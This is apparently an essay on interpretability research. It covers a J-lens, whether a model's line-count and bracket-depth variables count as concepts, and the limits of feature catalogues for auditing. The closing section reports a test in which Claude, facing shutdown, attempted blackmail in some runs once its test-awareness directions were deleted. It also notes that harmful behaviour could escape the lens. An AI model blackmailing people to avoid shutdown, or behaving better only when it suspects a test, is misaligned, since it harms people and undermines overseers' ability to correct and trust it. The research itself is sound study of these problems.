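They also point to an earlier finding from Anthropic that a model's account of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it actually added them. The same could easily be true of line length. Claude might correctly report that a line has 46 characters, then wrongly explain that it counted the letters one at a time. It would have access to the result but not the method, much as people generally know what they see but not how their brains produce it.

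Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, distinguish three claims in their commentary:

- Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning.
- These representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a global workspace of the kind that the theory describes in the brain.

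Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for the first claim is strong, but they aren't yet convinced of the second. They point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on the model's output, so the wide influence of these directions inside the model is less surprising. Ostrow and colleagues support this concern mathematically by deriving the lens's preferences without assuming a workspace. They say these preferences explain earlier findings, but they take no position on whether a workspace exists.

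We need only the first claim to judge the line count, but the second affects how much we can infer from one successful test. If all accessible representations share the same mechanisms, a model that can spell a length can probably also compare it with a limit or use it in a plan. Otherwise, each ability needs its own test.

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face explainer, also reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

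*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) provides further support from three open models, two of which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Deleting the direction for a concept that a question depended on changed the answer in about 30% to 40% of cases, while deleting the direction for an unrelated word never changed it. In one of the looped models, deleting the concept during the second pass alone had no effect, because later passes recomputed it. Similarly, in experiments on counts, if deleting a line length leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have recomputed the length from the text.

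These replications make it more likely that the lens finds directions that models use. None of them repeats the line-length experiment, which used eleven passages and should be rerun with more.

### A protocol for another variable

We can use the same approach on bracket depth, with some changes. A model that writes code has to track how many brackets are open. We want to know whether it can also report that number and reason with it.

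1. **Separate depth from what usually goes with it.** The fragments `f([a, [b, (c` and `f([a], [b], [c, [(d` both have four open brackets, but the second has six opening brackets in total. Include long and short fragments at every depth, so that the model can't rely on length either.

2. **Find the automatic variable.** Train a probe for depth, then replace the state for one depth with the state for another while the model continues the code. If it closes the number of brackets appropriate to the new depth, the experiment has found a state that the model uses as depth. Deleting the state would not establish this.

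3. **Check that the lens can handle small numbers.** Depths are usually below ten, the range in which number swaps are most likely to fail. Start with a sentence that states a number, such as "The tower has three floors", and ask for the first letter of that number. Swapping "three" for "five" should change the answer from T to F. If it doesn't, a failure with brackets will mean very little, and it would be better to use another method of changing the number.

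4. **Give the same code with three tasks.** Ask the model to continue the code, to say how many brackets are open, and to give the first letter of that number. Record where numbers appear in the lens, and repeat each task with the swap. For the continuation, also add a number's vector at full strength, since there may be no number there to swap.

5. **Look for a shared source.** Replace the automatic depth from step 2 and ask how many brackets are open. Also look for fragments on which the model closes the wrong number of brackets, and check whether its answers contain the same errors. Brackets are visible in the text, so a model can easily count them again. Doing the replacement at every position after the last bracket makes this harder to miss, because a recount from the earlier tokens would still give the true depth.

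6. **Try more varied uses.** Tell the model that a style guide forbids more than three levels of nesting, and ask whether the code complies. Ask how deep the code would be with one more opening bracket, or which of two fragments is deeper.

7. **Add a second task.** When Anthropic's researchers had a model do a sum silently while also thinking about a topic, the answer to the sum appeared in the lens in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it had only the sum to do. Automatic tracking of brackets should suffer less from such a distraction than deliberate counting does.

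The main outcomes would support different descriptions of the variable:

| When the experimenter replaces the automatic depth | Most likely description |
|---|---|
| Only the closing brackets change, and the model can't say how many are open | The variable is machinery, and the model has no usable concept of depth |
| Only the closing brackets change, but the model can say how many are open | The model has a separate way of working out the depth |
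| The closing brackets and the stated number change, but judgements about the style guide don't | The model can report the variable but makes little use of it in reasoning |
| The closing brackets, the stated number and the other judgements all change | The variable supplies a quantity that the model can use much as it uses other concepts |

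## What the answer implies for claims that models think in human terms

The claim that language models think in human terms can mean at least four things, and only some of them depend much on whether bookkeeping variables count as concepts.

### Four claims

- *Naming*: people can describe the model's variables in human words.
- *Sharing*: people have the same concepts as the model.
- *Access*: the model reports and reasons with human concepts.
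- *Sufficiency*: human concepts are enough to explain everything the model computes.

We could name a model's variables even if the model didn't think in human concepts, just as we can name the quantity a thermostat tracks although the thermostat has no concepts. A model could also do all its reasoning with human concepts and use other variables for the rest of its work.

On one reading, the sufficiency claim is true of anything we understand, including the weather, because every explanation people give uses human concepts. The more interesting reading is that the model's behaviour results from concepts that the model itself has and shares with us.

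| Claim | If bookkeeping variables are concepts | If they are machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | No change, since people can describe the line count whatever its status | No change |
| Sharing | The claim has to cover a large number of low-level variables, each of which needs its own comparison with people. Line length would pass | The claim covers less and is easier to defend, but bookkeeping features with familiar names no longer count as evidence for it |
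| Access | Little change. The model would have some concepts that it doesn't normally reason with | Little change. The number that appears when someone asks for a line's length can still be a human concept |
| Sufficiency | Line length is no counterexample, though something else may be | False, because the line count affects the output and isn't a concept |

Someone who thinks that models are human-like throughout therefore faces a trade-off. Classifying the count as machinery makes the sharing claim easier to defend but refutes the sufficiency claim. Classifying it as a concept avoids that refutation but makes the sharing claim harder to defend. They may be tempted to switch between the two classifications, citing low-level features as human concepts when they have familiar labels but dismissing them as machinery when they don't.

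### Keeping human likeness out of the criterion

Suppose researchers find a variable that affects much of what a model writes, and no human description fits it. Someone who believes that models have only human concepts can reply that the variable is machinery rather than a concept. If their only reason is that people have nothing like it, no discovery could count against their belief. "All the model's concepts are human" would be true by their definition of "concept", whatever the model was like.

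The criterion for a concept therefore must not refer to human likeness. Feldhus and Kopf's definition fails this test because it requires a description that people can understand. The requirement that a feature play the same role as a human concept also fails.

Evans's Generality Constraint requires that a thinker be able to recombine its abilities, and it would apply equally well to a creature that classified things in ways no person had thought of. The same is true of Camp's weaker version, Stich's requirement of inferential integration, and Shea's idea that concepts connect specialised systems to general reasoning.

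Stich's other requirement, access, is harder to assess. If access means being able to put a state into words, the test favours states that human language has words for. But people can recognise a face they can't describe, and show this by picking out the right photograph. Similarly, a model could show access to a variable that has no name by sorting new texts correctly after seeing a few examples.

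Beckmann and Queloz's account also passes as written, since it requires only that a feature connect diverse manifestations of one property. In practice, someone has to judge whether the inputs share a property. If people don't track that property, the feature will seem to respond to unrelated things, and researchers may dismiss it as incoherent.

The measurements can also introduce circularity. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers scored a million dictionary features by how sharply each one picked out a few vocabulary items through the J-lens. After they excluded features that simply trigger the next token, at most about 15% aligned with the J-space. But a feature with no word of its own would get a low score however the model used it, so a low score alone can't show that a feature is bookkeeping rather than a concept.

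The tests proposed earlier for the line count have a similar weakness because they use questions in English, such as one about the length of a password. Someone who ran only tests like these would find that variables with English names did better, and could mistake that result for a fact about the model.

### Having a name and being a concept

Even if the model has a concept of line length, that is weak evidence for alien concepts, because people have the same concept and an ordinary name for it. The model relies on it much more than people do and represents it along an unusual curve, but these differences in use and representation don't show that the concept's content is foreign to us.

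Gao and colleagues labelled a signal in the sparse transformer's bracket circuit "nesting depth", but it is closer to the density of opening brackets. Few people had a concept of this quantity before they read about the circuit, though anyone who can divide will understand it. The familiar label made the network look more human than it was. A catalogue of features may contain many such labels, and each may seem to support the claim that models share human concepts until someone tests the label.

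A single boundary head in Claude 3.5 Haiku has similar output when 5 characters remain on the line and when 17 do, so the best short description of what it tracks is "about 5 or about 17 left". Sounding odd isn't a good reason to exclude this as a concept. A better reason is that, as far as anyone has found, the network uses this output only in combination with the outputs of other boundary heads.

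These cases also show that the naming claim establishes little. Understanding a variable means being able to describe it, so the claim must hold for every variable researchers have understood, and the catalogue leaves out the rest. The automated descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored well for only about 0.3% of them. Neurons are a hard case because they tend to respond to several things at once, but the result shows that the successfully labelled variables can be a small and unrepresentative sample.

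### What the J-space supports

The access claim has the best evidence. Besides testing what the model could report, Anthropic's researchers tested silent reasoning, using 90 prompts that each required an unstated intermediate step. In one, the model had to work out that the prompt was about China before answering. To represent each intermediate step, they averaged the activations from other prompts that hinted at it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the intermediate steps.

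They then replaced either the J-space part or the remainder with the same part of a different intermediate, as in the experiment where the model thought of an item and named it. The table shows both sets of results.

| Task | Part exchanged | Share of the representation's variance | Successful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | J-space part | 6–7% | 59% |
| Naming an item | Remainder | About 93% | 5% |
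| Two-step reasoning | J-space part | 10–15% | 61% |
| Two-step reasoning | Remainder | 85–90% | 28% |

The reasoning task had the stricter standard, because the new answer had to rank first, not just in the top five. Even the remainder's 28% seems to depend mostly on the J-space, since it fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space values for the intermediate at their original levels, so that later layers couldn't write the new intermediate there.

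#### Why variance is a poor measure of importance

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, but human concepts could still account for more than a tenth of what the model does. Variance measures how much the activations vary along a direction, and the importance of that variation also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it.

Suppose an output y depends on two independent quantities, a and b:

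y = p × a + q × b

The share of the output's variance that comes from a is then

p² var(a) / (p² var(a) + q² var(b))

If a has a variance of 1 and b has a variance of 9, a accounts for 10% of the total variance in the activations. When the network responds equally to both, a also contributes 10% of the variance in the output. When it responds ten times as strongly to a, a contributes 100/109, or about 92%.

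A factor of ten is realistic for a single step. The researchers found that MLPs in the middle layers responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors from the layer before as to random vectors of the same length. A real network takes many nonlinear steps to produce an output, so the calculation only illustrates how a small share of the variance can have a large effect.

Features that are rarely active also have low variance. If a feature has strength s on a fraction f of tokens and is zero otherwise, its variance is s²f(1 − f). A feature with strength 3 on 1% of tokens has a variance of about 0.09, while one with strength 1 on half of them has a variance of 0.25. The dictionary features that align with the J-space tend to be stronger than average, and in the later middle layers they are also active less often.

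Some of the processing outside the J-space is also important. The exchanges tested reporting and multi-step inference, the tasks that depend on the J-space most. The researchers also deleted the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find an answer in a passage almost as well as before. The model relies on the J-space so much more for some tasks than for others that a single percentage would be misleading.

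The results are also less clear outside Claude. In his commentary on the paper, Neel Nanda describes his partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping the intermediate step in two-step questions had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better, so these swaps don't show that the model used the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. He failed to replicate the results on arithmetic and planning rhymes, which he thinks could be due to the weaker model or to errors in the experiments.

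#### What a lens that reads words can't find

The J-lens can find only vocabulary items, so it can't show that humans have a word for everything the model can reason with. The reasoning experiments have the same limitation, because the researchers chose intermediates they could name and would not have come across a nameless one.

The lens seems to miss something. At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top words and don't know whether they are noise, a concept without a single-word name or meaningful content they have failed to recognise. Early in the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies the dictionary features that align best with the J-space even more than it amplifies the J-lens vectors. The researchers take this as evidence that the lens captures only part of what the model can use freely.

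Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, which often express more than a single English token does. Nanda and two collaborators found that when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, the lens showed tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean?" They then steered the model away from these tokens while it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." It normally recognised the pun, but with the steering it praised the egg's nutritional value. The finding is preliminary, and deleting the tokens' directions had little effect. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar states that the lens can't find because no single token expresses them. If so, an inventory of a model's thoughts would depend partly on how its tokenizer divides text.

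We can still describe these bookkeeping states in ordinary language, so they aren't evidence of concepts beyond human understanding. They do show that a list of single tokens is too narrow to cover what a model represents.

Nanda also suggests why some variables wouldn't appear in the J-space. A consistent direction for a piece of information helps when many parts of a network write and read it, but isn't needed across the network when only one circuit produces the information and only one other uses it. The line count seems to be an example of the second case when Claude wraps text. This explanation meets the earlier requirement because it distinguishes bookkeeping from more accessible information by how widely the network uses it, without referring to people.

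Words may be prominent because language models output words, which makes it useful to keep information in a form close to words. Anthropic's researchers suggest that models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace, like the one people seem to have. The lens would be a poor tool for studying that part.

The swaps between countries are good evidence that a word's direction functions like the human concept, but the same test failed for number words at normal strength. The access claim is therefore well supported for some concepts in some tasks, but nobody has tested it for everything the model can reason with.

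### Evidence from other networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect shared concepts. It argues that different networks are coming to represent the world in similar ways because they all model the same reality. The researchers gave pictures to image models and the matching captions to language models, then checked how often an item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Better language models matched the image models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a complete match.

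*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when the similarity is spurious. After a correction for this, networks still overlapped somewhat in which items they represented as neighbours, but most of the evidence that their overall structures were converging disappeared.

Even strong convergence among networks wouldn't show that they converge on *human* concepts. T-Tech's study of line counts found that several open models represent the count along a smooth curve, as Claude does. This is probably because they all learned from wrapped text. The similarity doesn't make the count a concept, and people writing by hand judge the space by eye rather than counting.

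Chess provides better evidence of concepts that people lacked. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its activations for directions associated with its choice of moves. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that seemed new compared with human play. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. With only four people, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice.

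The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without needing names for the concepts. If they did acquire the concepts, the claim that people and models share them was false before the training and at least partly true afterwards. We should therefore distinguish concepts that people already have from those they could learn.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for machine concepts and for human concepts that we want to teach machines. The method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. In the paper's demonstrations, one new word controls the length of the model's answers and another makes the answers more varied. These demonstrations show that the model can learn to use such a word, but both properties are easy to describe in English, so neither is an example of a concept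 that English lacks.

Researchers could also use the method to test for concepts without requiring them to resemble human ones. They could train a new word for a variable that has no familiar description, then see whether the model can use the word in unfamiliar sentences, for instance to compare two paragraphs or to apply a rule. Success would largely meet Evans's condition. Because the rest of the model stays the same, the model could probably reason with the variable before the word was trained. The researchers would still have to check that the word didn't stand for something simpler that happened to fit the training examples.

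### Can a catalogue of features be complete?

The sufficiency claim is close to the *strong feature hypothesis*, which holds that everything a network computes consists of features, each of which people can understand on its own. There is good evidence for the weaker idea that networks represent many things as directions. The strong version matters for AI safety because some researchers have suggested listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. This would guarantee safety only if the list left out nothing important.

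Claude's line breaking shows several problems with this plan. A bookkeeping variable often makes sense only as part of a larger procedure. A programmer who found a counter in someone else's program would have to read the surrounding code to know what it was for. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell the line-break features apart from each one's activity on ordinary text.

A longer catalogue can also be less informative. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a large dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination. For line breaking, a dictionary could have a separate feature for each of the 11,325 pairs of character count and line width up to 150. Every entry would have a clear English description, such as "42 characters on a line of width 50", but the list would obscure the fact that the model compares two lengths.

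Some of what a network has learned may have no corresponding feature. Claude has states for the count, the width and the remaining space, but nobody has found a state for the rule that a line should end when the next word won't fit. The rule seems to be in the weights that compare these quantities. AlphaZero chooses moves partly by searching many possible continuations, so the reason for a move may lie in the whole search rather than in any single state.

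People can describe these weights and searches in words, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the boundary heads, but this supports only the naming claim. A complete list of Claude's concepts would leave out the rule for breaking lines even if it included the line count. Counting bookkeeping variables as concepts therefore doesn't make the sufficiency claim true.

### What an auditor could miss

An auditor can check whether a model is hiding something by looking for revealing words in the J-space, and this sometimes works well. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When Anthropic's researchers deleted the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail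 in 13 of the 180 runs. Nanda cautions that the deletion may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing such words, since what it has written affects what it does next.

An auditor who read only the J-space while Claude wrapped text would not see the count that determines where each line ends. A misplaced line break in an email hardly matters, but indentation in Python determines which instructions depend on a condition. An indentation mistake could make a program delete files it should have kept, and the J-space might contain nothing that explained the mistake.

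Another experiment by the researchers shows how much a list of relevant words can leave out. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask. The model then became more honest even when nobody interrupted it. They tested whether this improvement depended on the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean more honest behavior.

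| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, directions deleted | After training, directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting to having made up a software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Refusing a hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Deleting the directions removed nearly all of the improvement in the test about the made-up bug, but only about a quarter of it in the test about deception. In the deception test, the trained model was 0.33 points more honest than the untrained one when both kept the directions, and 0.25 points more honest when both had lost them. The remaining difference may depend on other words in the J-space or on changes that the lens can't detect. This unexplained change made the model more honest, but a harmful one could be just as hard to find.

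The researchers also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that the model no longer needs the J-space for it, much as it doesn't need the J-space to wrap text. They don't report an example of this.

The lens is still worth using because it takes little compute and can suggest explanations that an auditor wouldn't have thought of. Nanda expects it to be moderately useful for this purpose but to produce many false alarms and miss some important things. To find what it misses, an auditor can start from an error in the output, search the activations for a variable that predicts it, and replace that variable to see whether the error changes. This method works whether or not the variable has a name or counts as a concept.
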